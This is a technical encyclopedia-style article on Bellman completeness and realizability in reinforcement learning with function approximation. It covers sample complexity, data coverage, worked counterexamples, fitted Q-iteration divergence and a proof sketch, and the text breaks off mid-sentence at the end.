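# Bellman completeness: closure assumptions in sample-efficient reinforcement learning with function approximation

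## Markov decision processes, sample complexity and data coverage

Bellman completeness is a condition on the set of functions that a reinforcement learning algorithm may use to predict future reward. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each action brings some reward now and changes the situation the learner faces next. An algorithm can keep a separate estimate for each situation if there are only a few. If the situations are camera images or medical histories, there are far too many for that, so the algorithm has to generalize by picking a predictor from a class of functions, such as linear functions of some measured features or neural networks of a given shape. Many of the proofs that this works with a reasonable amount of data assume both that the class contains the right predictor and that it is closed, meaning that one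 step of lookahead from any function in the class gives another function in the class. Gene Li's essay *An Incomplete Theory for RL* calls this closure assumption "notorious" but standard.

### Values and Bellman operators

The usual model of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in every state, possibly at random. Total reward is either a sum over an episode of H steps (H is the horizon) or a sum over an infinite run, in which a discount factor γ < 1 multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γ^t. Results for one convention usually carry over to the other with H ≈ 1/(1−γ), because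 rewards much more than 1/(1−γ) steps ahead add little to the total.

The value function Q^π(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. Q* is the value function of the best policy. An agent that knows Q* can act optimally without further planning by following the greedy policy for Q*, which takes the action with the largest Q*(s,a) in each state.

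Suppose a machine is either working or broken, and γ = 0.9. Running a working machine earns 1 but breaks it half the time. Servicing it earns 0.5 and keeps it working. A broken machine stays broken and earns nothing. Always servicing is worth 0.5/(1−0.9) = 5. Running once and servicing afterwards is worth 1 + 0.9 · ½ · 5 = 3.25. So Q*(working, service) = 5 and Q*(working, run) = 3.25, and servicing is optimal even though running has the larger immediate reward.

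The Bellman operators turn this kind of reasoning into a procedure. Each takes a guess f at the value function and returns a new function, the expected reward plus the discounted value that f assigns to the next state:

(T f)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of f(s′,a′) ]

(T^π f)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[ f(s′,π(s′)) ]

The optimality operator T assumes the best next action according to f, while T^π assumes the action that π would take. One application of either is a Bellman backup. Q* is the only function that T leaves unchanged, and Q^π is the only one that T^π leaves unchanged. Starting from f = 0, repeated backups with T give these values for the working machine:

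| Backups | run | service | largest error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.653 | 1.805 | 3.195 |
| limit | 3.25 | 5 | 0 |

Servicing overtakes running at the third backup. The shrinking error is an instance of the contraction property: for any two functions f and f′,

‖T f − T f′‖∞ ≤ γ ‖f − f′‖∞,

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value over all state-action pairs. The reason is short. The reward is the same on both sides and cancels, an average of differences cannot exceed the largest difference, and γ multiplies what remains. The same holds for T^π. After k backups the error is therefore at most γ^k times the initial error, which for the machine puts it below 0.03 after 50 backups. With a finite horizon there is a separate function for each step, T carries a function for step h+1 to one for step h, and H backups starting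 from zero at the end of the episode give Q* exactly.

All of this supposes that someone knows the rewards and transition probabilities. A learner has only samples.

### What counts as few samples

The standard guarantee is that, with probability at least 1−δ, the algorithm outputs a policy whose value is within ε of the best. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the PAC ("probably approximately correct") promise. The sample complexity is the number of episodes, or of single transitions, that the algorithm needs to meet this guarantee.

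Without generalization, this number must grow with the number of states. Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound of order |S||A|H²/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Steier gives |S||A|H³/ε² as the exact rate when transitions may differ from step to step, which in effect makes H copies of the state space. These numbers are manageable for a small grid, but an 84 by 84 greyscale image can take 256^7056 values, so many that the power of H makes no practical difference.

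This is why a function class F is appealing. In *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) aimed for a sample complexity polynomial in the horizon, the number of actions, 1/ε and the logarithm of the class size, with no dependence on the number of distinct observations. Most later work shares this target.

The logarithm comes from supervised learning. Fix one classifier and test it on n independent labelled examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error rate misses the true one by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). A learner that wants to pick the best of |F| classifiers needs all the measurements to be good at once, and the chance that any of them fails is at most |F| times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving gives

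n = log(2|F|/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, about 3,500 labelled examples are enough for a million candidates, and about 6,300 are enough for a trillion. The number grows so slowly because each example can be used to test every candidate.

For infinite classes, a covering number replaces |F|. It is the number of functions needed so that every member of the class lies within ε of one of them. A linear class, f(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ⟩ with known features φ and d unknown, bounded weights θ, has a cover of roughly (1/ε)^d functions. The logarithm of this number is about d·log(1/ε), so the dimension d replaces log|F|, up to the factor log(1/ε).

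### The tree

A small log|F| is not enough by itself for sample-efficient reinforcement learning, even if F contains Q*. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford built the first version of a simple counterexample using partially observed states, and Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016) restated it for ordinary MDPs in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*.

The environment is a complete tree of depth H in which each action leads down its own branch. Transitions are deterministic, and rewards come only at the leaves. Each of the |A|^H leaves gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise, except for one unknown leaf that gives 1 with probability ½ + ε. Each possible position of that leaf determines an optimal value function Q*, which equals ½ + ε along the path to the leaf and ½ everywhere else. The set F of all these functions contains Q* wherever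 the leaf is, and log|F| is only H·log|A|.

A policy less than ε worse than optimal must reach the secret leaf with positive probability, so the learner must in effect find the best of |A|^H slot machines. Knowing F doesn't help, because F only implies that the secret leaf exists. An episode gives evidence only about the leaf where it ends, whereas a labelled example in supervised learning gives evidence about every candidate. Jiang and colleagues quote the standard bound for this problem, which is that any procedure choosing among K machines picks wrongly at least a third of the time on some instance unless it makes at least K/(72ε²) pulls.

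With H = 30, two actions and ε = 0.1, there are 2^30 leaves, a little over a billion, and the bound is about 1.5 billion episodes. The natural logarithm of the class size is 20.8, and a supervised learner with a class of that size, the same ε and a one-in-three chance of failure would need about 1,130 examples. Adding one step to the episode doubles the bound but adds only about 35 examples to what the supervised learner needs.

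Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, strengthened the example in two ways. First, they showed that the bound holds even if the algorithm can choose any data distribution, because the layout of the tree is known and an exploring learner could have gathered the same data itself. Second, they showed that it holds even with closure, by supplying a helper class G that contains the backup of every function in F, with log|G| at most 2H·log|A|. Sample-efficient learning therefore requires some restriction on the environment or on how the data relate to it. Jiang and colleagues consider such instances "fairly pathological" and expect real problems to have much more structure. This is a fair reply, but theorists still need to specify that structure.

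### Access to the environment, and coverage

How well a learner can do depends on how it gets its data. In batch (or offline) reinforcement learning, it receives a fixed dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′), where the pairs (s, a) follow some distribution μ. In online reinforcement learning, it plays whole episodes with policies of its own choosing, always from the given starting states. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) also describes several stronger kinds of access. A generative model, or global simulator, returns a sampled reward and next state for any pair the learner queries. A local simulator lets the learner return only to states it has already visited. With μ-resets, the learner can start episodes from an exploratory distribution μ as well as from the usual start. Simulators can draw a second next state from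 the same pair, but a log of past episodes almost never contains one when the state space is large. These stronger kinds of access don't help in the tree, because a learner that could jump straight to any leaf would still have a billion leaves to test.

For a fixed dataset, the usual way to state what the tree lacks is concentrability. Write d^π(s,a) for the frequency with which policy π visits a pair (at each step separately, if the horizon is finite). The concentrability coefficient is

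C = max over π, s, a of d^π(s,a) / μ(s,a).

If C = 50, no policy visits any pair more than 50 times as often as it appears in the data. In the tree, some policy reaches each of the |A|^H leaves with certainty, and any μ must give at least one leaf a probability of |A|^−H or less, so C is at least |A|^H whatever the dataset. Chen and Jiang show that, under closure, a standard batch algorithm needs a number of transitions proportional to C·log|F|, up to factors in 1/ε and 1/(1−γ). Their upper bound is consistent with the tree example because it is still exponential in H there, through C.

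C can also be small in very large state spaces. Chen and Jiang give the example of an environment with a modest number of hidden positions, each of which can produce an unlimited variety of images. Some data distribution achieves a C equal to the number of positions times the number of actions, however many images there are. With a hundred grid cells and four moves, that C is 400. In online learning, where no dataset exists in advance, the corresponding quantity is coverability, the smallest C that any data distribution could achieve in the given environment.

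The ratio compares visits to single state-action pairs. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, discuss an environment with one state and two actions, where C = 2 if the actions in the data were chosen by coin flip. A method that ignores states and reweights whole trajectories has to compare the probabilities of complete action sequences instead, and for a deterministic policy over 30 steps that ratio is 2^30. Avoiding this "curse of horizon" is their main argument for learning value functions.

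Concentrability over all policies is a heavy demand on data that nobody collected for the purpose. Partial coverage, or single-policy coverage, asks for the same bound only for one comparison policy, usually the optimal one π*:

C_π* = max over s, a of d^π*(s,a) / μ(s,a).

If every run starts with the machine working, the logbook of an operator who always services the machine has C_π* = 1. Its C over all policies is infinite because it contains no instance of running the machine. A learner with this logbook has enough data to evaluate the best policy but no evidence that running the machine is worse. Any algorithm that relies on partial coverage has to handle this missing evidence.

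### Three difficulties

Li's essay divides the obstacles in large state spaces into generalization, exploration and error amplification. Supervised learning also faces generalization, and log|F| or d measures its difficulty. Exploration (coverage, when the data are fixed) means getting data from the parts of the state space that matter. Li presents a version of the binary tree as an example of error amplification, because its long horizon makes even a class of modest log-size hard to learn. Chen and Jiang's version suggests that the tree is instead an example of the exploration problem, since it remains just as hard when the learner is given closure.

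Error amplification, the compounding of errors over steps, would occur even with perfect coverage. A learner that cannot compute T f exactly has to estimate it, and each estimate builds on the last. Suppose that in the machine example each backup underestimates the value of servicing by 0.1. Repeated backups then converge to the solution of x = 0.4 + 0.9x, which is 4 instead of 5, so an error of 0.1 per backup becomes a total error of 1. In general, if the error per backup is at most η at every state-action pair, the total error can grow to η/(1−γ), or Hη over a finite horizon. Regression controls only the average error over the data, which can be small even when the error is large at the pairs a new policy visits. Coverage limits how far these two errors can differ.

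More data reduces the part of η that comes from sampling noise, so amplification of that part by a factor of H is tolerable. The other part arises when F contains no function close to T f. The regression then returns the nearest function in F, and the misfit enters the target of the next regression, however large the dataset. This can happen even when F contains Q*, because the intermediate functions that the algorithm backs up are not Q*. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, likewise hold that a class containing the right value function is not enough for sample-efficient reinforcement learning. Closure removes the misfit by assumption. If the backup of every function in F is also in F, then F contains the correct answer to each regression, and only sampling noise accumulates.

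## Bellman completeness and realizability defined and compared

Realizability requires the function class F to contain the target. In its basic form, the target is the optimal value function, so Q* ∈ F. A stronger form, all-policy realizability, requires Q^π ∈ F for every policy π. Bellman completeness concerns the intermediate functions that an algorithm computes. It requires F to contain the Bellman backup of every function in F, including functions that are not the value function of any policy.

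In the discounted setting, the same function class F is used at every step. In the finite-horizon setting, each step h has its own class F_h, and the class for step H+1 contains only the zero function because no reward follows the end of the episode. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025) states the conditions for linear classes in this per-step form.

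| Condition | Discounted | Finite horizon (for every step h) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realizability | Q* ∈ F | Q*_h ∈ F_h |
| All-policy realizability | Q^π ∈ F for every π | Q^π_h ∈ F_h for every π |
| Completeness for T | T f ∈ F for every f ∈ F | T f ∈ F_h for every f ∈ F_{h+1} |
| Completeness for T^π | T^π f ∈ F for every f ∈ F | T^π f ∈ F_h for every f ∈ F_{h+1} |
| Two-class completeness | T f ∈ G for every f ∈ F | T f ∈ G_h for every f ∈ F_{h+1} |

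Completeness for T^π suits the task of evaluating a given policy, and completeness for T suits the search for the best policy. A class that is closed under T^π for every π is also closed under T, because T f = T^π f when π is the greedy policy for f. The converse is false. The class {Q*} is closed under T in any discounted environment, since T Q* = Q*. But in the machine example, backing up Q* with the policy that always runs the machine gives servicing a value of 0.5 + 0.9 · 3.25 = 3.425 instead of 5, so {Q*} is not closed under that policy's operator. Closure under T is therefore trivial to satisfy when Q* is known, but it becomes a substantive assumption when Q* is unknown and F has to be large.

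All the completeness conditions are defined using an operator that depends on the rewards and transition probabilities, so closure is a property of the class and the environment together. Li points out in *An Incomplete Theory for RL* that the usual phrase, "the class satisfies Bellman completeness", is therefore slightly inaccurate.

### Why closure implies realizability

If F is finite and closed under T, then it contains Q*. To see this, take any f in F. The repeated backups f, T f, T²f, … all lie in F, so they must eventually repeat, with T^j f = T^k f for some j < k. Let D = ‖T^j f − Q*‖∞. By the contraction property, the k−j further backups multiply this distance by at most γ^(k−j). But they also return to T^j f, so D ≤ γ^(k−j) · D, which is possible only if D = 0. Hence Q* = T^j f ∈ F. The same argument with T^π in place of T gives Q^π ∈ F.

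This proves more than realizability, since it shows that every member of a finite closed class becomes Q* after finitely many exact backups. In a discounted problem, repeated backups usually approach Q* without ever reaching it, so very few finite classes are exactly closed. Chen and Jiang use finite classes to simplify the statistics, but also give bounds for classes that are only approximately closed.

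An infinite class can be closed under T and still not contain Q*. Suppose an environment has one state, one action, a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, so that Q* = 10. The set of all constants c with 0 ≤ c < 10 is closed under T, because 1 + 0.9c is below 10 whenever c is, but it does not contain 10. This does not hurt a learner, because the class has members arbitrarily close to 10. A linear class with finitely many features and unrestricted weights contains the limits of its own sequences, so if it is closed under T, it contains Q*. With a finite horizon H, no limit is needed, because H backups from zero give Q* exactly and closure keeps each of them in the class for its step.

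The two-class version does not imply realizability. Let F = {0} and let G contain only the reward function R, which is the backup of zero. Then T f ∈ G for every f ∈ F, but F does not contain Q* unless Q* is zero everywhere. Jiang and Xie note that anyone who uses a separate class G must also assume that F is realizable.

### A two-state environment

The implication does not run the other way, and a very small environment is enough to show it. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to itself, there is only one action, and all rewards are zero. A function on this environment is a pair of numbers (x, y), its values at states 1 and 2. With one action there is nothing to maximize over, so T and T^π are the same operator:

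T(x, y) = (γy, γy).

Both entries depend on y because both states lead to state 2. The true value function is (0, 0). Let φ = (1, 2) be a feature. We compare three classes, each containing the one before it.

| Class | Contains Q* = (0, 0)? | Closed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {0} | yes | yes: T(0, 0) = (0, 0) |
| multiples of φ, i.e. all (w, 2w) | yes, with w = 0 | no: T(w, 2w) = (2γw, 2γw) |
| all pairs (x, y) | yes | yes: every backup is a pair |

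With γ = 0.9, the backup of φ is (1.8, 1.8). No nonzero multiple of (1, 2) has two equal entries, so the backup of every nonzero function in the middle class falls outside the class. This one-parameter class contains the exact answer but is not Bellman complete, and fitted iteration on a class of this kind can diverge even with unlimited data.

The three classes also show that closure is not monotone. Enlarging {0} to the multiples of φ breaks closure, and enlarging the class again to all pairs restores it. Realizability is monotone, since a class that contains Q* still contains it after more functions are added. Closure is not monotone because F both supplies the functions to back up and has to contain the results. The two-class version gives the second role to G, so adding functions to G can only help, while adding functions to F can only create new backups that G must contain. With a finite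 horizon, a function added to F_h may be the missing backup of a function in F_{h+1}, but F_{h−1} must then contain the added function's own backup. Only the class for the first step can grow without risking closure, because no earlier class has to contain its backups.

The size of a class does not determine whether it is closed under T. The constant pairs (c, c) also form a one-parameter class, and this class is closed because T(c, c) = (γc, γc).

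Knowing the class, the rewards and Q* is not enough to tell whether the class is complete, because completeness also depends on the transitions. If the class is still the multiples of φ and only the transitions change, so that each state leads to itself, the operator becomes T(x, y) = (γx, γy). The backup of (w, 2w) is then γ · (w, 2w), so the class is now closed. The rewards are unchanged, and Q* is zero in both environments.

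Several writers regard non-monotonicity as the least attractive feature of the assumption. In supervised learning, as Jiang and Xie observe, the standard remedy for underfitting is a richer class, which cannot make the best available approximation worse. Enlarging the class can, however, break closure. Li finds this seriously at odds with practice, where nobody expects an algorithm to fail because one function was added to its class. Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, make a similar complaint about neural networks with billions of parameters, for which choosing features by hand to preserve closure is not feasible. As the last row of the table shows, a class that can represent every function is always closed. In a large state space, though, such a class is far too big, and the smaller classes that are useful may or may not be closed.

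### Inherent Bellman error

Exact closure is rarely plausible outside special environments, so most results allow for a certain amount of failure. The usual measure is the inherent Bellman error, the largest distance from the backup of a function in F to the nearest function in F:

I(F) = sup over f ∈ F of ( inf over g ∈ F of ‖g − T f‖ ).

The inherent Bellman error is zero if F is closed under the Bellman operator. With a helper class G, the approximating function g ranges over G instead of F. The finite-horizon version takes f from F_{h+1} and g from F_h at each step h, then takes the maximum error over all steps. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition for linear classes.

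The inherent Bellman error depends on the norm, which the definition leaves open. Zanette and colleagues use the largest error over all state-action pairs. In the two-state environment with γ = 0.9, the multiple of φ nearest to (1.8, 1.8) in this norm is (1.2, 2.4), with an error of 0.6 at both states. For the backup of (w, 2w) the error is 0.6 · |w|, so the inherent Bellman error is infinite if w is unbounded. To get a useful number, one has to bound the weights, as Zanette and colleagues do by keeping all values within a fixed range. If |w| ≤ 1, then (1.2, 2.4) is no longer in the class, the nearest member to (1.8, 1.8) is φ itself, and the inherent Bellman error is 0.8.

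Bounding the weights can also break closure. In the environment with one state, a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the class of all constants is closed, but the class of constants between −1 and 1 is not, because the backup of 1 is 1.9. Jiang and Xie mention that theorists usually prevent this with assumptions on the size of the features and rewards.

Chen and Jiang measure the distance as an average squared error over the data distribution μ. This suits regression, but it can hide a failure of closure where there are no data. Suppose the dataset for the two-state environment contains only transitions from state 1. The function 1.8φ = (1.8, 3.6) agrees with the backup (1.8, 1.8) at state 1, so the data-weighted distance is zero. But at state 2, which is missing from the data, the function's value is twice the backup's. A small inherent Bellman error in this norm is therefore reassuring only when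 combined with a coverage condition.

A single worst-case number also says nothing about where in the class closure fails. Zanette (2022), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, measures the violation as a function of distance from the true value function. For a linear class that contains the true value function, the violation grows in proportion to this distance. Zanette summarizes it with a coefficient β, the largest fraction of the Bellman error f − T f that the class cannot capture:

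β = sup over f ∈ F of ( inf over g ∈ F of ‖g − T f‖_μ ) / ‖f − T f‖_μ,

where ‖·‖_μ is the root of the average squared value over the data. A closed class has β = 0. For the multiples of φ, with data split equally between the two states and γ = 0.9, the Bellman error of φ is (−0.8, 0.2), with a norm of 0.583. The best fit to the backup in average squared error is (1.08, 2.16), which leaves a residual with a norm of 0.569. So β is about 0.98, and nearly all of the Bellman error is invisible to a learner restricted to this class. With γ = 0.5, the same calculation gives about 0.45.

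### Linear completeness and all-policy realizability

Many of the sharpest results concern linear classes with known features φ. Linear Bellman completeness means that for every weight vector θ there is another weight vector θ′ such that, for all s and a,

⟨φ(s,a), θ′⟩ = R(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of ⟨φ(s′,a′), θ⟩ ].

With a finite horizon, the discount factor disappears and the features may differ from step to step. Linear all-policy realizability means that for every policy π there is a θ^π with Q^π(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ^π⟩. Ke and colleagues connect linear completeness with value iteration, which backs up one linear function after another, and linear all-policy realizability with policy iteration, which evaluates one policy after another. Zanette and colleagues state that neither condition implies the other, as does Che (2025) in *A Tutorial*.

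The two-state environment shows that all-policy realizability does not imply Bellman completeness. It has one action and therefore one policy, whose value function is zero. The class of multiples of φ contains this function, so it is all-policy realizable, but it is not closed. An example by Ke and colleagues shows the same gap in an environment with a choice of actions and no infinite loop. In the start state s₁, the learner chooses between two actions with the same feature vector, (1,0,0). One leads to s₂ and the other to s₃. Each of these states has a single action, with feature vector (0,1,0) at s₂ and (0,0,1) at s₃. If the episode lasts two steps and every step gives a reward of 1, every policy has the same value function, which is 2 for both actions at s₁ and 1 at s₂ and s₃. The weights (2,1,1) represent it.

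The features also allow a function that assigns 1 to s₂ and 0 to s₃. Its backup is 1 + 1 = 2 for the action leading to s₂ and 1 + 0 = 1 for the action leading to s₃. The two actions share a feature vector, so no linear function can give them different values, and the class is not closed. Adding a feature that distinguishes the two actions at s₁ makes the class closed, because it can then represent every function. Removing a feature so that s₂ and s₃ share one also makes it closed, because every function in the class then gives s₂ and s₃ the same value, and both actions at s₁ get the same backup. The class is therefore closed with two or four features but not with three, although all-policy realizability holds in every case.

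For the other direction, we can use a device from *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024), which describes two-step environments with a single feature in which the backup turns a weight w into |w|. In our example, the first step offers two actions, left and right, both with feature 1 and no reward. Left leads to state x and right leads to state y. Both x and y offer the actions up, with feature +1 and reward 1, and down, with feature −1 and reward −1.

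This environment is linearly complete. The reward at the second step is linear in the feature, with weight 1. If a function has weight w at the second step, the best action in either state has value max(w, −w) = |w|, so the backup assigns |w| to both left and right, and the weight |w| represents it at the first step. But all-policy realizability fails. Under the policy that goes up in x and down in y, left has value 1 and right has value −1, and no weight can represent both values because left and right have the same feature.

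The two examples show why the conditions differ. Completeness for T involves only policies that are greedy for some function in the class. In the environment with x and y, a greedy policy goes up in both states if w is positive and down in both if w is negative, so the policy that causes the trouble never arises. But completeness applies to every function in the class, including those that cannot be the value function of any policy, such as the function that assigns 1 to s₂ and 0 to s₃. Linear MDPs, whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features, satisfy both conditions, but Zanette and colleagues show that each condition also holds in environments that are not linear MDPs.

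### Policy completeness

Some algorithms use no value functions and work with a class Π of policies instead. The literature on these algorithms has its own closure assumption with a similar name. In the finite-horizon form that Krishnamurthy and colleagues use in their paper on environment access, a class Π satisfies policy completeness if for every π ∈ Π and every step h there is a policy π̃ ∈ Π such that, in every state s of that step,

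π̃_h(s) = argmax over a of Q^π(s,a).

The class must contain the greedy improvement of each of its members. In the machine example, the policy that always runs the machine earns about 1.82 from a working machine, while servicing once and then running forever would earn about 2.14. The greedy improvement of the always-run policy is therefore to service, so a class containing only the always-run policy is not complete. A class containing only the always-service policy is complete because that policy is its own greedy improvement.

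Policy completeness implies that Π contains an optimal policy, much as Bellman completeness implies that F contains Q*. But it concerns only which action is best, not how a function class represents the values. The two-state environment has a single policy, so its policy class is complete whichever value functions F contains. Conversely, closure of F under T does not guarantee that the greedy policies of F form a complete class, because the greedy improvement of π depends on Q^π, which F may not contain.

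The known results on whether policy completeness is necessary mostly concern learners with μ-resets, which allow episodes to start from an exploratory distribution. With policy completeness and good concentrability, Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), which fixes the last step's actions first and works backwards, needs only polynomially many episodes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that without policy completeness, finding a nearly best policy in a class of 2^H policies can take a number of episodes exponential in the horizon H, even with a concentrability coefficient of 6. In that result, the class need not contain an optimal policy. If it does contain one, PSDP can still fail, even with a horizon of two, because it chooses the second step's action by its average result over the reset distribution, which can give weight to a state that is unreachable from the real start. Their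 paper left open whether a better algorithm could succeed in this case.

Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets*, used GPT 5.6 Pro to answer the question in the negative. Even if Π contains an optimal policy and the concentrability coefficient over all policies is at most 4, some environments require exponentially many episodes in H. In these environments, an episode from the usual start earns a reward only if all of the first H/2 actions are correct. Resets into the first half of the episode don't help, because their rewards look the same unless the learner also knows the correct actions for most of the second half, and resets into the second half reveal nothing. The observations are so varied that the learner almost never sees the same one twice, so it can't recognize where it is.

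Li shows that the exponent drops from order H to order √H under pushforward concentrability, a stricter coverage condition that bounds P(s′|s,a)/μ(s′) for every transition. The improvement is modest at realistic horizons. With two actions, a coefficient of 8 and H = 100, the leading factor in Li's upper bound is 2^80, compared with 2^100 possible action sequences. Better access to the environment helps more. Krishnamurthy and colleagues consider learners that can use μ-resets and also return to any state they have already visited. For environments with a modest number of hidden states underlying the observations, and again under pushforward concentrability, they give an algorithm that needs only polynomially many episodes for any policy class, complete or not.

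## How closure enters the proofs: regression targets and double sampling

Standard proofs use Bellman completeness for two purposes. Some algorithms approximate repeated Bellman backups by solving a sequence of regressions, and closure ensures that the class contains the correct answer to each one. Others search directly for a function that satisfies the Bellman equation f = T f, and closure lets them measure from ordinary data how far a candidate is from satisfying it. Very small examples show that these needs are separate, because one kind of algorithm can fail where the other succeeds.

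### Fitted Q-iteration

Fitted Q-iteration is the standard batch algorithm based on repeated regression. It starts from any function f₀ in F and a dataset of n transitions (s, a, r, s′). In round k it gives each transition the label r + γ · max over a′ of f_{k−1}(s′,a′), and then picks the function in F that fits these labels best:

f_k = argmin over f ∈ F of L_D(f; f_{k−1}), where

L_D(f; f′) = (1/n) · Σ ( f(s,a) − r − γ · max over a′ of f′(s′,a′) )².

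After the last round, fitted Q-iteration outputs the greedy policy for f_k. With a finite horizon, as in lecture slides by Jamieson, it starts from the zero function after the final step and works backwards, running one regression per step. Chen and Jiang point out that DQN, a deep learning algorithm, approximates fitted Q-iteration when it updates its labelling network slowly.

Least-squares regression estimates the average label for each input. The average label at (s,a) is the expected reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state according to f_{k−1}, which is (T f_{k−1})(s,a). So the correct answer in round k is the backup of the previous function. The expected loss L_μ, which is what L_D approaches as the dataset grows, makes this explicit:

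L_μ(f; f′) = ‖f − T f′‖²_μ + γ² · E[ Var( max over a′ of f′(s′,a′) | s,a ) ].

The variance term is label noise. It depends on f′, which is fixed during the round, but not on f, so minimizing the loss also minimizes the distance to the backup. If F contains the backup, regression on a large enough dataset will come close to it. Otherwise, the approximation error carries into the next round.

### Divergence with infinite data

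In the two-state environment of the previous section, where T(x, y) = (γy, γy), the multiples of φ = (1, 2) are realizable but not closed. Suppose the dataset is infinite and half of it comes from each state. If the current function is (w, 2w), every label equals 2γw, and the next coefficient v minimizes

½(v − 2γw)² + ½(2v − 2γw)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5v = 6γw, so v = (6γ/5)·w. Each round multiplies the coefficient by 6γ/5, which exceeds 1 when γ > 5/6. With γ = 0.9 the factor is 1.08, so a starting coefficient of 1 grows to about 47 after 50 rounds and about 2,200 after 100, although the correct coefficient is 0.

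Jiang and Xie credit Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) with discovering this kind of failure. It occurs even though there is no sampling noise, the optimization is exact, and the class has a single parameter and contains the correct value function. Coverage is also good, with a concentrability coefficient of only 2. The regression step causes the failure. The backup takes (1, 2) to (1.8, 1.8), which reduces the largest value, but the regression then replaces (1.8, 1.8) with (1.08, 2.16), which raises the value of state 2 above where it started. Every label in the next round depends on that value, so the error keeps growing. With the class of constant pairs (c, c), which is closed, each round multiplies c by γ and the algorithm converges to the correct value function.

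Convergence also depends on the data distribution. If a fraction p of the data comes from state 1, the factor becomes 2γ(2−p)/(4−3p), and for γ = 0.9 it exceeds 1 only when p is above one third. A run that starts in state 1 spends one step there and all later steps in state 2. If the data are weighted by the discounted time such a run spends in each state, p is 0.1 and the factor is 0.92, so the algorithm would converge. Batch learners usually can't count on data with this weighting, because other policies collected their data.

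Another way to prevent divergence is to restrict how the algorithm fits its labels. *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) discusses "averagers", such as nearest-neighbour smoothing with fixed centres. These never increase the largest difference between two functions, so a backup followed by such a fit is still a contraction and the iterations converge. Least squares on φ lacks this property, as the jump from 1.8 to 2.16 shows. Requiring an averager narrows the choice of function classes and excludes neural networks.

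### The proof under closure

Chen and Jiang give a short proof that fitted Q-iteration succeeds when F is finite and closed and the concentrability coefficient C is moderate. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and functions in F lie between 0 and V_max = R_max/(1−γ). The n transitions are independent, with (s,a) drawn from μ.

The proof first bounds the error of a single regression. Let f′ be the previous function and g a candidate for the next one. For each transition, let X be the squared error of g minus the squared error of T f′. The decomposition above implies that the mean of X is ‖g − T f′‖²_μ, the quantity to bound. The regression chooses the g with the smallest total squared error. Closure ensures that T f′ is one of the candidates, so the sample average of X for the chosen g cannot be positive. The proof must then show that the mean of X cannot be much larger than its sample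 average.

Hoeffding's inequality would do this, but it ignores a helpful fact. The variance of X is at most 4V_max² times its mean, so the noise in the comparison fades as g approaches the backup. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account. Write x for the mean of X and ℓ for ln(|F|²/δ). With probability at least 1−δ,

x ≤ √( 8·V_max²·x·ℓ/n ) + 4·V_max²·ℓ/(3n).

Since x appears on both sides, solving for it shows that x is at most a constant times V_max²·ℓ/n. Chen and Jiang, whose version also covers approximate closure, get a constant of 56/3. The squared error therefore shrinks like 1/n, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would give only 1/√n.

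The logarithm contains |F|² because the bound has to hold for every pair of g and f′. All rounds use the same dataset, so f′ depends on the data and can't be known in advance. Covering every possible f′ only doubles the log |F| term. Jiang and Xie explain that this dependence on the data is also why closure is assumed for the whole class. The algorithm only needs the backups of the functions it visits, but which functions it visits depends on the random data.

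The next step follows the error from round to round. Write

f_k − Q* = (f_k − T f_{k−1}) + (T f_{k−1} − T Q*).

The first bracket is the regression error. Under any distribution ν of state-action pairs that some policy can produce, the average size of the second bracket is at most γ times the distance between f_{k−1} and Q* one step later. The action at that later step is the best one according to f_{k−1} or Q*, whichever has the higher maximum. Some policy can produce this later distribution too, so the same split applies to f_{k−1} − Q*, and so on back to f₀. The result is a discounted sum of regression errors, each under a different distribution, plus a remainder of at most γ^k · V_max.

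So far the proof has bounded the regression errors only under μ. Concentrability extends the bound to the other distributions, because it implies that ‖g‖_ν ≤ √C · ‖g‖_μ for any function g. With η² for the bound on the squared regression error,

‖f_k − Q*‖_ν ≤ √C · η/(1−γ) + γ^k · V_max.

Finally, an error in the values has to be turned into a loss for the policy. If the greedy policy for f_k picks a worse action than the optimal one, then f_k must overrate the chosen action, underrate the optimal one, or both. The loss at each step is at most the sum of these two errors, and adding up over the discounted steps contributes another factor of 1/(1−γ):

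loss ≤ 2·√C · η/(1−γ)² + 2γ^k · V_max/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.9, 57 rounds are enough to bring the last term below 0.05·V_max. Requiring the other term to be at most ε·V_max gives the theorem, which is that the number of transitions needed is of order

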